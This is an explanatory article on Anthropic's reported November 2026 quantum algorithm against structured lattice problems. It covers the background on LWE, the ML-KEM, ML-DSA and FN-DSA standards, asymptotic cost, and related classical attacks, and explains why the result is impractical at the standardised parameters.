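# Claude's quantum attack on lattice cryptography (November 2026)

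## Lattice encryption and the standards built on it

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind much of the newest encryption on the internet. Unreleased versions of its Claude models found the results. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that, on very large inputs, solves some of the problems behind two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, much faster than any earlier method. But the algorithm is far slower than existing attacks at the sizes used in practice, Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* for the news site CyberScoop.

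Both standards belong to post-quantum cryptography, which covers encryption and signature methods meant to resist attack by future quantum computers. These methods were developed because the older ones will not resist such attacks.

### Public keys and quantum computers

In public-key cryptography, each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which the user keeps secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Key agreement uses the same kind of mathematics to let two computers establish a shared secret key even if an eavesdropper sees everything they send. They then encrypt their traffic with a fast symmetric cipher such as AES, in which both ends use the same key. A digital signature is a short string that the owner of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the public key can use the signature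 to check that it came from that owner and that nobody has altered the message since.

A browser needs both key agreement and signatures to connect securely to a website. Key agreement keeps outsiders from reading the connection. Signatures show that the browser has reached the real website, rather than an impostor who has agreed on one key with the browser and another with the server and can read everything sent between them.

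Public-key cryptography depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product can compute the private key. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a user adds a public point on a curve to itself a secret number of times and publishes the result. An attacker has to work out the secret number. Ordinary computers have no fast method for either task.

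In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that turns both factoring and computing discrete logarithms into a search for a hidden period, the interval at which a sequence repeats. Finding the period makes it possible to factor a number such as 15. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is four. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7², or 49, which leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With larger numbers, these neighbours only share factors with the target, and one more quick step extracts them. For a real RSA key, the period is far too long to find by listing powers, but a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm can find it.

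Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break a real RSA or elliptic-curve key. According to *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), a review by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, the largest number that a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15. But estimates of the machine required have fallen quickly. Experts used to expect that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, in the superconducting design that Google pursues. In June 2025 the researcher Craig Gidney lowered that estimate to below one million through better software alone. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026) reported an estimate from the quantum-computing company Oratomic that a machine built from neutral atoms would need only 10,000 qubits to break P-256, a widely used elliptic curve.

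An attacker can record encrypted traffic now, store it until a large enough quantum computer exists, and then use Shor's algorithm to recover the key that the two ends agreed on and read the whole conversation. Engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". It threatens anything that must stay secret for a decade or more, and later upgrades can't protect traffic the attacker has already recorded. A forged signature, by contrast, helps an impostor only at the moment of the connection, so the old signature methods remain safe until such a computer exists. The move to post-quantum methods therefore began with key agreement. The symmetric ciphers that encrypt the bulk of the traffic need no replacement.

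### Lattices

Most of the replacements are based on lattices. A lattice is the set of points you can reach from an origin by taking whole numbers of steps, forwards or backwards, along a fixed set of arrows. On squared paper, for example, one arrow might go four squares right and one up, and another seven right and three up. The points you can reach with these two arrows form a slanted, regular grid over the whole sheet. The same construction works with three arrows in three dimensions and with five hundred arrows in five hundred dimensions.

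The shortest-vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to the origin, other than the origin itself. In this example, two steps along the first arrow and one step back along the second lead to a point one square right and one square down from the origin. It is about 1.4 squares away, while the arrows are about 4.1 and 7.6 squares long. The point is easy to spot on paper, but in hundreds of dimensions, with long arrows that point in nearly the same direction, there are too many combinations to search. Nobody knows a fast method for lattices in general. A related problem is to find the lattice point closest to a target that is not on the lattice.

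In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier describes the hard lattice problem as finding the shortest periodicity in a large lattice that looks random. A lattice vector is a periodicity because sliding the whole grid along it moves every point onto another point. Shor broke RSA by finding a different, one-dimensional periodicity, so it was reasonable to look for a quantum attack on lattices. In April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted what looked like one. The nine-step attack would have broken some lattice schemes and come close to breaking the new standards. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the last step, where Chen had wrongly assumed that a quantum state was periodic.

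The episode did not affect the standards, but it was a reminder that no one has proved lattice problems are hard. Confidence in the standards rests on decades of failed attempts to solve these problems with ordinary computers. Schneier noted in 2024 that researchers had put much less work into quantum methods.

### Learning with errors

Cryptographers make keys from a lattice using a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which is to recover a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. In a toy version, the secret is the pair (3, 5) and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Each equation starts from a row of two random public numbers. The row (2, 7) gives 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7. The row (4, 1) gives 4 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 17, which leaves 0.

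Anyone who sees those rows with the answers 7 and 0 can find the secret by school algebra. Write the unknowns as *a* and *b*:

2*a* + 7*b* = 7
4*a* + *b* = 0

Doubling the first equation gives 4*a* + 14*b* = 14, and subtracting the second leaves 13*b* = 14. Modulo 17 the only solution is *b* = 5, because 13 × 5 = 65 = 3 × 17 + 14. Substituting 5 for *b* in the first equation gives 2*a* = 7 − 35 = −28, which is 6 modulo 17, so *a* = 3. This is Gaussian elimination, and a computer can do it quickly for thousands of unknowns.

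Adding an error of +1 to the first answer and −1 to the second changes the published answers to 8 and 16, since one step back from 0 on this clock is 16. The same algebra now gives 13*b* = 0, so *b* = 0 and *a* = 4. These values fit both published equations, but both are wrong. Elimination multiplies and adds the errors along with the equations, and with hundreds of unknowns the combined errors become too large to recover the right values.

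The secret can still be recovered from the data. Suppose there is a third row, (1, 1), whose answer is 8 with no error. The false solution gives 4 + 0 = 4, which is 4 away from the published answer. Of the 289 possible pairs, only (3, 5) comes within 1 of all three published answers. Anyone can try every pair when there are two unknowns, but ML-KEM-768, the most common version of the key-agreement standard, has 768 unknowns, which is far too many for this method.

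The three equations also define a three-dimensional lattice. It consists of every triple of answers that some pair of secret numbers would produce without errors, together with every triple that differs from one of these by multiples of 17. The true answers, written as (7, 17, 8), are a point in the lattice. The published answers, (8, 16, 8), lie outside it, one unit away from that point in two of the three directions. To find the secret, an attacker must find the lattice point nearest to the published one.

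A person who knows the secret can use the equations and their errors to receive encrypted messages. The three rows and their answers, 8, 16 and 8, serve as the public key. To send one bit, a sender adds some of the equations together, say the first and the third, which gives the row (3, 8) with the answer 16. She leaves the answer unchanged to send a 0, or adds 8, roughly half of 17, to send a 1, which makes the answer 7. The receiver uses the secret to compute the true value for that row, 3 × 3 + 8 × 5 = 49, which leaves 15. If the receiver gets 16, it is off by 1 and the bit must be 0. If the receiver gets 7, it is off by 8, about as far as possible on the clock, and the bit must be 1. When the numbers are large, an eavesdropper who cannot compute the true value cannot tell the two cases apart.

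Real schemes follow this outline closely. Patton and Schwabe (2025) build a working version step by step in *Prepping for post-quantum* and show why the sender must add fresh errors. Without them, an attacker could use elimination to find which equations she had combined and recover the message. In matrix form, the public key is a random matrix *A* together with *t* = *As* + *e*, where the secret *s* and the error *e* both have small entries. These entries must be small enough for the receiver to read the bits correctly but large enough that an attacker cannot guess them.

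Security arguments use a slightly different form of the problem. An attacker receives either a genuine pair (*A*, *As* + *e*) or the same kind of matrix paired with a random vector, and must decide which it received. LWE counts as hard if no attacker can do noticeably better than guessing at random. Patton and Schwabe explain that if nobody can tell a public key or a ciphertext from random numbers, neither can leak anything about the message.

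### Polynomials in place of numbers

Plain LWE requires a lot of data. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, and the toy scheme needs a whole set of numbers to send one bit. ML-KEM addresses both problems by using polynomials in place of single numbers.

The polynomials have *n* coefficients, where *n* is a power of two. They multiply in the ordinary way, except that −1 replaces *x*ⁿ. This is called working modulo *x*ⁿ + 1, and the resulting number system is a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. Multiplying by *x* moves each coefficient one place along, except the last, which moves to the front with its sign reversed.

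With *n* = 4 and the modulus still 17, the list (1, 2, 3, 4) stands for 1 + 2*x* + 3*x*² + 4*x*³. Multiplying by *x* changes the list to (13, 1, 2, 3), because 4*x*⁴ becomes −4, which is 13 modulo 17. Two further multiplications give (14, 13, 1, 2) and (15, 14, 13, 1). The four lists, written side by side as columns, form a matrix with 16 entries. Multiplying any polynomial by the original one has the same effect as multiplying its coefficients by this matrix. The original four numbers therefore determine all 16 entries, and with *n* = 256, a list of 256 numbers determines a matrix with 65,536 entries.

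A lattice made from such blocks has extra algebraic symmetry and is called a structured lattice. Its size depends on the degree *n*, which is the size of each block, and the rank *k*, which is the number of blocks. Ring-LWE is the version of LWE with a single block (*k* = 1). Module-LWE is the general case, in which the secret consists of *k* polynomials and the matrix is a *k* by *k* square of polynomials. Its total dimension is *n* times *k*. With *n* = 256 and *k* = 3, the matrix contains nine polynomials, or 2,304 numbers, while an unstructured lattice of the same dimension would need 589,824.

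The polynomials also make the scheme faster. Each coefficient can carry one bit, so a single ciphertext holds 256 bits. The number-theoretic transform, a fast way to multiply polynomials, reduces the arithmetic enough that ML-KEM sometimes takes less processor time than elliptic-curve schemes. Schemes built on unstructured lattices lack these advantages and need larger keys.

For years it was an open question whether attackers could also benefit from the symmetry. Patton and Schwabe wrote in 2025 that the polynomial *x*²⁵⁶ + 1 had no algebraic structure known to permit attacks, and that was a fair account of the evidence. The new algorithm uses the symmetry. The best practical attacks ignore it and treat a structured lattice like any other, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, on the blog of the security firm Trail of Bits.

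### ML-KEM and ML-DSA

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition for post-quantum methods in 2016. Cryptographers submitted 82 schemes and spent three rounds attacking one another's work. In 2022 NIST chose four schemes, three of them based on lattices, and in August 2024 it published final standards for three of the four.

ML-KEM, which NIST numbers FIPS 203, is the standard for key agreement. *CRYPTREC* (Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of the scheme for the Japanese programme of that name, traces it to an entry called CRYSTALS-Kyber. KEM stands for key-encapsulation mechanism, in which one side generates a random key, encrypts it under the other side's public key and sends it. ML-KEM adds a layer to the LWE encryption described above, so that an attacker learns nothing useful even from watching how a server reacts to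 ciphertexts the attacker has made. In the standard's abstract, Alagic, Dang and Moody tie ML-KEM's security to the difficulty of Module-LWE and say it is believed "at present" to resist quantum computers.

The standard fixes *n* at 256 and the modulus at 3,329. It offers three parameter sets, with *k* equal to 2, 3 or 4, named ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 after the product of *n* and *k*. The main drawback of moving away from elliptic curves is the extra bandwidth. A key agreement with ML-KEM-768 takes 2,272 bytes (1,184 for the public key and 1,088 for the ciphertext), compared with 64 bytes for X25519, the elliptic-curve method that most connections used before.

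ML-DSA (FIPS 204), the corresponding standard for signatures, is based on the Dilithium entry. It too works with polynomials of degree 256 and rests on Module-LWE. The public key is again *t* = *As*₁ + *s*₂, with both short vectors secret. In a simplified account, the signer picks two fresh short vectors *y*₁ and *y*₂, computes *w* = *Ay*₁ + *y*₂, and hashes *w* together with the message to get a challenge *c*. The signature contains *z*₁ = *cs*₁ + *y*₁ and *z*₂ = *cs*₂ + *y*₂. Anyone can check that *Az*₁ + *z*₂ equals *ct* + *w*, which holds only if the signer's numbers fit the public key. The check also requires *z*₁ and *z*₂ to be short, because anyone can find long ones by elimination. The fresh vectors must be large enough to hide the secret ones. Patton and Schwabe show that when the fresh vectors are too small, a handful of signatures reveals the secret.

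NIST rates each parameter set by comparison with a symmetric method that it already trusts. The ratings below are those in Cloudflare's 2025 review.

| Parameter set | Purpose | NIST level | Meant to be at least as hard as |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | key agreement | 1 | finding an AES-128 key by exhaustive search |
| ML-DSA-44 | signatures | 2 | finding a collision in the hash function SHA-256 |
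| ML-KEM-768 | key agreement | 3 | finding an AES-192 key by exhaustive search |
| ML-DSA-65 | signatures | 3 | finding an AES-192 key by exhaustive search |
| ML-KEM-1024 | key agreement | 5 | finding an AES-256 key by exhaustive search |
| ML-DSA-87 | signatures | 5 | finding an AES-256 key by exhaustive search |

Both standards raise the rank from one level to the next and leave the degree at 256. This matters because the new algorithm's advantage appears as the degree grows, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, published it as the first outside assessment of the papers.

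### How costs grow

Cryptographers compare attacks by how their running time grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm takes polynomial time if its running time grows like a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It takes exponential time if *n* is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ, where each extra unit of size doubles the work. Quasi-polynomial time lies between the two. The exponent grows with *n*, but only about as fast as a fixed power of log *n*, as in *n* raised to the power log *n*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the new algorithm quasi-polynomial on the day of its release (Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*), and CIRG's assessment places it in this class for lattices of fixed rank.

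The gaps are enormous once *n* is large. This table gives the number of steps as powers of two, with logarithms to base 2:

| *n* | Polynomial: *n*² | Quasi-polynomial: *n*^(log *n*) | Exponential: 2^*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2^8 | 2^16 | 2^16 |
| 256 | 2^16 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^20 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 65,536 | 2^32 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |

Exponential growth in the work needed for an attack makes encryption practical, because a slightly larger key adds little work for the user and a great deal for the attacker. If the attacker's work grows only polynomially, as it does with Shor's algorithm against RSA, that advantage is lost. Quasi-polynomial growth greatly reduces it, because the designer must enlarge the key many times over to gain the security that a small increase used to give.

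Statements of this kind are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as the input becomes very large but leave open what happens at any particular size. In the first row of the table the quasi-polynomial algorithm has no advantage, and at *n* = 8 it is slower. Constants can push the crossing point much further out. Suppose, for illustration, that an algorithm takes *n*^(10 log *n*) steps. It is still quasi-polynomial, and for large enough *n* it beats 2ⁿ by any margin. But it doesn't become faster until *n* is nearly 1,000, and at *n* = 256 it needs 2^640 steps where the exponential method needs 2^256.

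### Where the standards are in use

ML-KEM spread quickly for a standard that dates from 2024. According to Ryan, its main uses include TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and most web servers and browsers support it, including Chrome and Safari. The messaging services Signal and iMessage also use it, as does OpenSSH, the usual program for logging in to remote servers. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*, a page of live traffic statistics, lists Chrome 131, Edge 131 and Firefox 132 as the first versions to support post-quantum key agreement. Cloudflare has announced that it also added ML-KEM to its service for IPsec, a protocol for encrypted tunnels between networks. By October 2025, more than half of the human traffic to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum encryption, and by April 2026 the share was over 65%. These figures cover only one company's network,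 though a very large one.

ML-DSA is much less common. Software libraries have begun to support it, and some systems use it to sign software and certificates, but Ryan had seen it in few protocols. One reason is that replacing signatures seemed less urgent, since recorded traffic is no use to a forger. Another is that opening a secure web page involves several signatures, and post-quantum signatures and their public keys are large. Websites also can't change their certificates alone, because browsers and certificate authorities have to change with them. By April 2026 the work seemed more urgent because quantum computers appeared closer. Cloudflare argued that authentication had become the top priority, since an attacker with a single forged key could push malicious software updates or log in at will. It expected the change to take years.

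Most ML-KEM on the web is used in hybrid encryption, which combines two key-agreement methods so that an attacker must break both. The usual combination is ML-KEM-768 with X25519. It protects against an unexpected weakness in ML-KEM for as long as X25519 remains secure. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break X25519, leaving ML-KEM as the only protection. In 2024, after Chen's attack had failed, Schneier was already urging crypto-agility, which means building systems so that their operators can quickly replace one cryptographic method with another.

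## What the main paper proves

Anthropic titled the main paper *Galactic quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral and module lattices*. Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it outperforms others only on inputs too large to occur in practice. The title covers two results, one for integral lattices and one for module lattices, the structured kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on. Aaronson wrote about the paper on 30 November, shortly before its release, and gave a longer title that limits the second result to module lattices "of Small Rank Over Power-of-Two Cyclotomic Rings".

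### Module lattices

Both ML-KEM and ML-DSA use power-of-two cyclotomic rings. Small rank means that the lattice has few blocks.

CIRG describes the algorithm as an attack on "certain module-lattice problems", including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. The attacker needs a large quantum computer to run it, but the input is ordinary numbers like those in a public key.

For a lattice of degree *n* and rank *k*, CIRG gives the running time as *n*^(poly(*k*) log *n*), ignoring factors polynomial in the input length. Here poly(*k*) is an unspecified polynomial in the rank, such as *k*² or *k*³. Since *n* = 2^(log *n*), the running time can also be written as 2^(poly(*k*) × (log *n*)²). The exponent is then the product of a factor that depends only on the rank and a factor that depends only on the degree.

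If *k* stays fixed while *n* grows, poly(*k*) is a constant that the O absorbs, and the running time becomes *n*^(O(log *n*)), or 2^(O((log *n*)²)), which is quasi-polynomial. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises (log *n*)² from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by about a quarter, whereas the exponent of an exponential algorithm would double. Doubling the new algorithm's exponent, starting from *n* = 256, would require polynomials about ten times as long.

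If *n* stays fixed while *k* grows, the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank *k*. At *n* = 256, it is 2^(64 × poly(*k*)). The older attacks treat the lattice as one object of dimension *n* × *k*, and their exponent grows roughly in proportion to that dimension. If poly(*k*) were *k*², for illustration, doubling the rank would quadruple the new algorithm's exponent but only double that of the older attacks. The next table keeps the total dimension at 1,024 and divides it into blocks in four ways.

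| Degree *n* | Rank *k* | New form, if poly(*k*) = *k*² | Plain exponential, 2^(*nk*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 512 | 2 | 2^324 | 2^1,024 |
| 256 | 4 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,024 |
| 128 | 8 | 2^3,136 | 2^1,024 |

The new form is much faster with a single large block, no faster with four blocks, and far slower with eight. These figures leave out the constants, so they don't estimate the work needed to attack a real key, but they show why the word "small" matters in the longer title. An unstructured lattice is the extreme case, with blocks of size one and as many blocks as dimensions.

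Both standards gain security by adding blocks, and the new algorithm scales badly as blocks are added. CIRG therefore describes the theorem's significance conditionally, saying that if the standards were to grow "in a certain way", namely through larger *n*, their security against quantum computers would rise much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

### Aaronson's correction about rank

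Aaronson first wrote about the paper before seeing it. Assuming the claim was correct, he concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", and that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were not really post-quantum. He gave the running time as *n*^(polylog(*n*)), a looser form in which the exponent may be any fixed power of log *n*, and did not mention the rank. He reported that the constants were apparently bad enough to make the algorithm impractical even on a quantum computer that could run Shor's algorithm, but added that constants very often improve. He expected the field to fall back on generic, unstructured LWE, which still appeared unbroken.

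After the release Aaronson added an update, which the software developer Michael Tsai quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026). He directed readers to commentary on X by Chris Peikert, one of the three cryptographers who introduced Ring-LWE in 2010, and called it very helpful. He said the most important new information was the attack's dependence on rank. For any fixed rank the attack scales as *n*^(O(log *n*)), but it is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. Aaronson still regarded the scaling in *n* as much better than anyone had known or expected, and better than anything possible with known classical methods. But he now wrote that the effect on encryption based on Ring-LWE and Module-LWE might depend strongly on whether the rank dependence can be improved.

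The correction matters more for Module-LWE than for Ring-LWE. His first conclusion still holds for the versions of Ring-LWE that the theorem covers, because Ring-LWE has rank one. For Module-LWE it holds only if the rank stays fixed, because the theorem does not give quasi-polynomial time when the rank grows with the security level.

### Integral lattices

The other half of the title has drawn much less comment, and CIRG's assessment deals only with module lattices. In an integral lattice, the dot product of any two lattice vectors is a whole number. You get the dot product by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. The lattice on squared paper with arrows (4, 1) and (7, 3) is an example. Their dot product is 4 × 7 + 1 × 3 = 31. Each arrow's dot product with itself is the square of its length, which is 17 for the first and 58 for the second. Every other vector in the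 lattice is a whole-number combination of these arrows, so all the other dot products are whole numbers too.

The definition concerns only lengths and angles, so an integral lattice need not have the symmetry of module lattices. Every lattice whose points have whole-number coordinates is integral, including the lattices that come from plain LWE. A fast algorithm for finding short vectors in all integral lattices, without further conditions, would therefore break unstructured systems as well. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on those systems. The result for integral lattices must therefore hold under conditions that exclude them, and knowing that a lattice is integral is not enough to tell whether a system based on it is at risk.

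### Earlier algorithms

Before the paper, the best practical attacks on lattice schemes took exponential time. They rely on lattice reduction, which improves a lattice's arrows by searching for short vectors in one part of the lattice at a time. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) notes that cryptographers usually model the running time as exponential in the size of that part. Larger keys force the attacker to work with larger parts.

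Theorists had recently improved slightly on exponential growth. In September 2026, Hu's *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* gave a classical algorithm for unstructured LWE that takes about 2^(*n*/ln ln *n*) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. The double logarithm grows so slowly that it is only about 2.4 at *n* = 65,536. Ignoring constants, this reduces the exponent from 65,536 to about 27,000, while the quasi-polynomial exponent at the same *n* is 256. Hu's analysis assumes that the public numbers are independent of one another, which is not true of ML-KEM, where a few polynomials determine the whole matrix. In October, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* extended the approach to structured lattices with the same kind of running time, under conditions that include small secrets and errors.

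Quantum algorithms had come closer in some respects. In 2016 and 2017 cryptographers found quantum methods for ideal lattices, the rank-one case, but the vectors these methods produced were not short enough to solve Ring-LWE. Chen's withdrawn claim of 2024 would have gone further than Anthropic's theorem does. *Beyond LWE* (2026) records that Chen claimed a polynomial-time algorithm that would work on every lattice of dimension *n* and find vectors within a factor of about *n*^4.5 of the shortest.

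*Cyclotomic Cosets* (September 2026) gave a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for a related problem over the same family of number systems. Its input is a quasi-polynomial number of quantum states that encode LWE equations in superposition. A public key supplies only ordinary numbers, so the result does not apply to encryption. The new theorem, by contrast, reaches quasi-polynomial time on Ring-LWE and Module-LWE themselves, at least in some versions.

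### Modulus and error size

The phrase "some versions" is needed because LWE is a family of problems, whose difficulty depends on the dimension, the modulus and the size of the errors. In the toy example of the previous section, with arithmetic modulo 17 and errors of at most 1, only the pair (3, 5) fitted all three equations. If the errors could be as large as 8 either way, any answer would be possible for any secret, and the equations would reveal nothing. If the errors were still at most 1 but the modulus were in the thousands, most wrong candidates would miss the published answers by a wide margin. Attacks on LWE therefore tend to work only when the modulus is large compared with the errors.

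Such conditions can be very specific. Hu's theorem, for example, covers two versions of LWE. In the first, the modulus grows like a fixed power of *n* and the errors grow more slowly than any power of *n*. In the second, the errors may grow like a power of *n*, but the modulus must be much larger, quasi-polynomial in *n*. Neither includes the case where the modulus and errors grow like similar powers of *n*.

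According to Ryan, the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank have an outsized effect on whether Anthropic's attack succeeds. The theorem is also hard to apply to a standard, because an asymptotic theorem needs a rule for how the modulus and the errors change as *n* grows, and ML-KEM has no such rule. Its modulus and degree are fixed, and its errors are never larger than 3. ML-DSA has the same fixed degree and a modulus of 8,380,417. To learn anything about these schemes, one has to calculate how much computation the attack needs at exactly those values. CIRG did so for the smallest parameter sets and found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few. Ryan notes that Anthropic's own paper says the attacks are not practical for the parameter sets of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

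### FN-DSA and the NTRU problem

Ryan names FN-DSA (FIPS 206) as a third scheme whose security analysis the result could affect. FN-DSA is a signature scheme based on Falcon, the remaining lattice scheme among the four that NIST chose in 2022. It rests on the NTRU problem instead of Module-LWE. The signer picks two secret polynomials *f* and *g* with small coefficients and publishes the quotient *h* = *g*/*f*, computed modulo a fixed number. The coefficients of *h* look random. An attacker has to find two polynomials with small coefficients whose quotient is *h*.

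This too is a search for a short vector in a module lattice. The lattice consists of all pairs of polynomials in which the second equals *h* times the first, up to multiples of the modulus. The secret pair (*f*, *g*) is an unusually short vector in it. The lattice has rank two because its vectors are pairs, and the ring is again a power-of-two cyclotomic one. FN-DSA's lattices therefore belong to the broad class named in the paper's longer title.

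FN-DSA scales differently from the other two standards. Its two versions have degrees 512 and 1,024 but the same rank. Its higher security level thus comes from a larger *n*, and according to the theorem, security grows more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had assumed. Still, Ryan stresses that the new algorithm gains its advantage at extremely large degrees, much larger than these. He concludes that the result does not break FN-DSA, ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but that cryptographers should reassess the key strengths of all three. CIRG's published cost figure covers only ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44.

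### What Anthropic does not claim

Anthropic reported no improvement in classical attacks on any mainstream lattice cryptosystem, structured or unstructured, so the paper doesn't help an attacker who lacks a large quantum computer. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems, and CIRG adds that other findings in the release strengthen the theoretical case for those systems. The panel views this as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems will resist quantum computers.

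That evidence is weaker than a proof, because a search can miss an attack that exists. Its strength depends on how hard the searchers tried. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

### The separate classical attacks

Other work improved classical attacks on structured lattices in the weeks before the release. In a footnote, CIRG distinguishes Anthropic's result from these attacks, which run in slightly subexponential time and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. A computer can try all 2ⁿ settings, and the hypothesis held that no algorithm could avoid exponential growth in running time.

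OpenAI made the refutation public on 26 October 2026 and credited it to one of its models. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reported for the Russian science site N + 1 that Anthropic's model had independently reached the same result. OpenAI's algorithm takes subexponential time to count the settings that meet all the conditions. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, pointed out that the refutation does not show that P equals NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

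This algorithm is galactic too. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's parameters that the version achieving the main bound does nothing cleverer than try every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Szeider also checked the statement that OpenAI had verified in the proof-checking language Lean, and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that is still subexponential.

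The refutation matters for lattices because an LWE problem can be rewritten as yes-or-no conditions on the binary digits of the secret. CIRG cites no paper, but a document dated 21 November fits its description. The title page of that document, Smart (2026), *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, credits ChatGPT, "with a lot of prompting from" the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The paper begins with Ring-LWE over a power-of-two cyclotomic ring, where the modulus is also a power of two, every coefficient of the secret is 0 or 1, and the errors are spread evenly over a known range. If a theorem from the ETH work holds and the range of errors grows slowly enough with *n*, the secret can be found in subexponential time. Later parts extend the method to other secrets, moduli and rings, and to unstructured LWE.

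For errors of fixed size, the exponent in Smart's result grows roughly like *n*/√(log *n*). At *n* = 65,536, again ignoring constants, that is 16,384, compared with 256 for Anthropic's algorithm at fixed rank. Smart's method needs no quantum computer, but it inherits the enormous thresholds of the ETH algorithm, so the document gives no key size at which it would overtake lattice reduction.

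## Why the algebraic structure of a lattice matters

Anthropic's main theorem applies to structured lattices, and the company found no comparable result against unstructured ones. The designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA chose structured lattices because they make keys far smaller. Long before November 2026, some cryptographers had argued that smaller keys did not justify the security risk of the added structure.

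### What structure saves

FrodoKEM is the best-known key-agreement scheme based on plain LWE. Its middle version, FrodoKEM-976, targets the same security level as ML-KEM-768, but its public key is 15,632 bytes, about thirteen times ML-KEM-768's 1,184.

The difference in key size comes from *t* = *As* + *e*. The random matrix *A* adds little to either key, because both schemes send only a short seed from which the other side regenerates it. In ML-KEM-768, *t* consists of three polynomials, each with 256 12-bit coefficients, which take 1,152 bytes in total, and the seed adds 32. In FrodoKEM-976, *t* is a 976-by-8 grid of 16-bit numbers, which takes 15,616 bytes, and the seed adds 16.

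FrodoKEM needs eight columns because combining two lists of numbers in plain LWE produces only one number, whereas one polynomial in ML-KEM carries 256 bits of the message. With eight secrets on the receiver's side and eight on the sender's, FrodoKEM gets 64 numbers that carry three bits each, for a total of 192 bits.

A complete key agreement takes about 31,400 bytes with FrodoKEM-976 and 2,272 with ML-KEM-768. An internet packet usually holds at most about 1,500 bytes, so ML-KEM's public key fits into one packet and FrodoKEM's needs eleven. Both computers must also generate and multiply a matrix of 952,576 numbers, compared with 2,304 for ML-KEM. This extra work matters little during a large download, but it adds up on a busy server that opens many short connections. NIST kept FrodoKEM in its competition as an alternate until the third round, then dropped it in 2022.

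That year Aaronson asked people why the standards should "dance on the ledge" when larger keys would allow the use of a problem less likely to be solved by a clever algorithm. He wrote in November 2026 that he had never received an answer that fully made sense to him.

### Attacks on ideal lattices

The worry was not new. In 2009 Craig Gentry introduced a system for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, and built it on ideal lattices, the rank-one case. The usual version works modulo *x*ⁿ + 1 with *n* a power of two, as ML-KEM does. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein writes in the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) that he pointed out weaknesses in ideal-lattice problems in 2014, that other researchers took the ideas much further, and that a quantum computer could now break Gentry's system in polynomial time.

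The simplest ideal lattice consists of all multiples of one polynomial, called its generator. In the simplest systems that use such lattices, the private key is a short generator, and the public key describes the same lattice with long vectors. Such a lattice has infinitely many generators, because multiplying one by a unit, meaning a polynomial with an inverse in the ring, gives another. With *n* = 4, for instance, 1 + *x* − *x*³ is a unit, since its product with −1 + *x* − *x*³ is 1. Most of the generators are long and useless to an attacker.

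So security depended partly on how well attackers understood the units. In 2014 Kirsten Eisenträger, Sean Hallgren, Alexei Kitaev and Fang Song gave a quantum algorithm that computes the units in time polynomial in the degree. Power-of-two cyclotomic rings were especially vulnerable because mathematicians already knew many of their units explicitly. A 2025 paper by Jean-François Biasse and Song describes the full attack on Gentry's system. Its analysis of the attack's speed relies on a conjecture in number theory, and Bernstein considers the evidence for that conjecture overwhelming.

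Most ideal lattices have no unusually short generator. The quantum algorithms of 2016 and 2017 find only mildly short vectors in these lattices, longer than the shortest by a factor of roughly 2^√*n*, or about four billion at *n* = 1,024, ignoring constants. An attack on Ring-LWE would need vectors within a far smaller factor of the shortest, one that grows like a fixed power of *n*.

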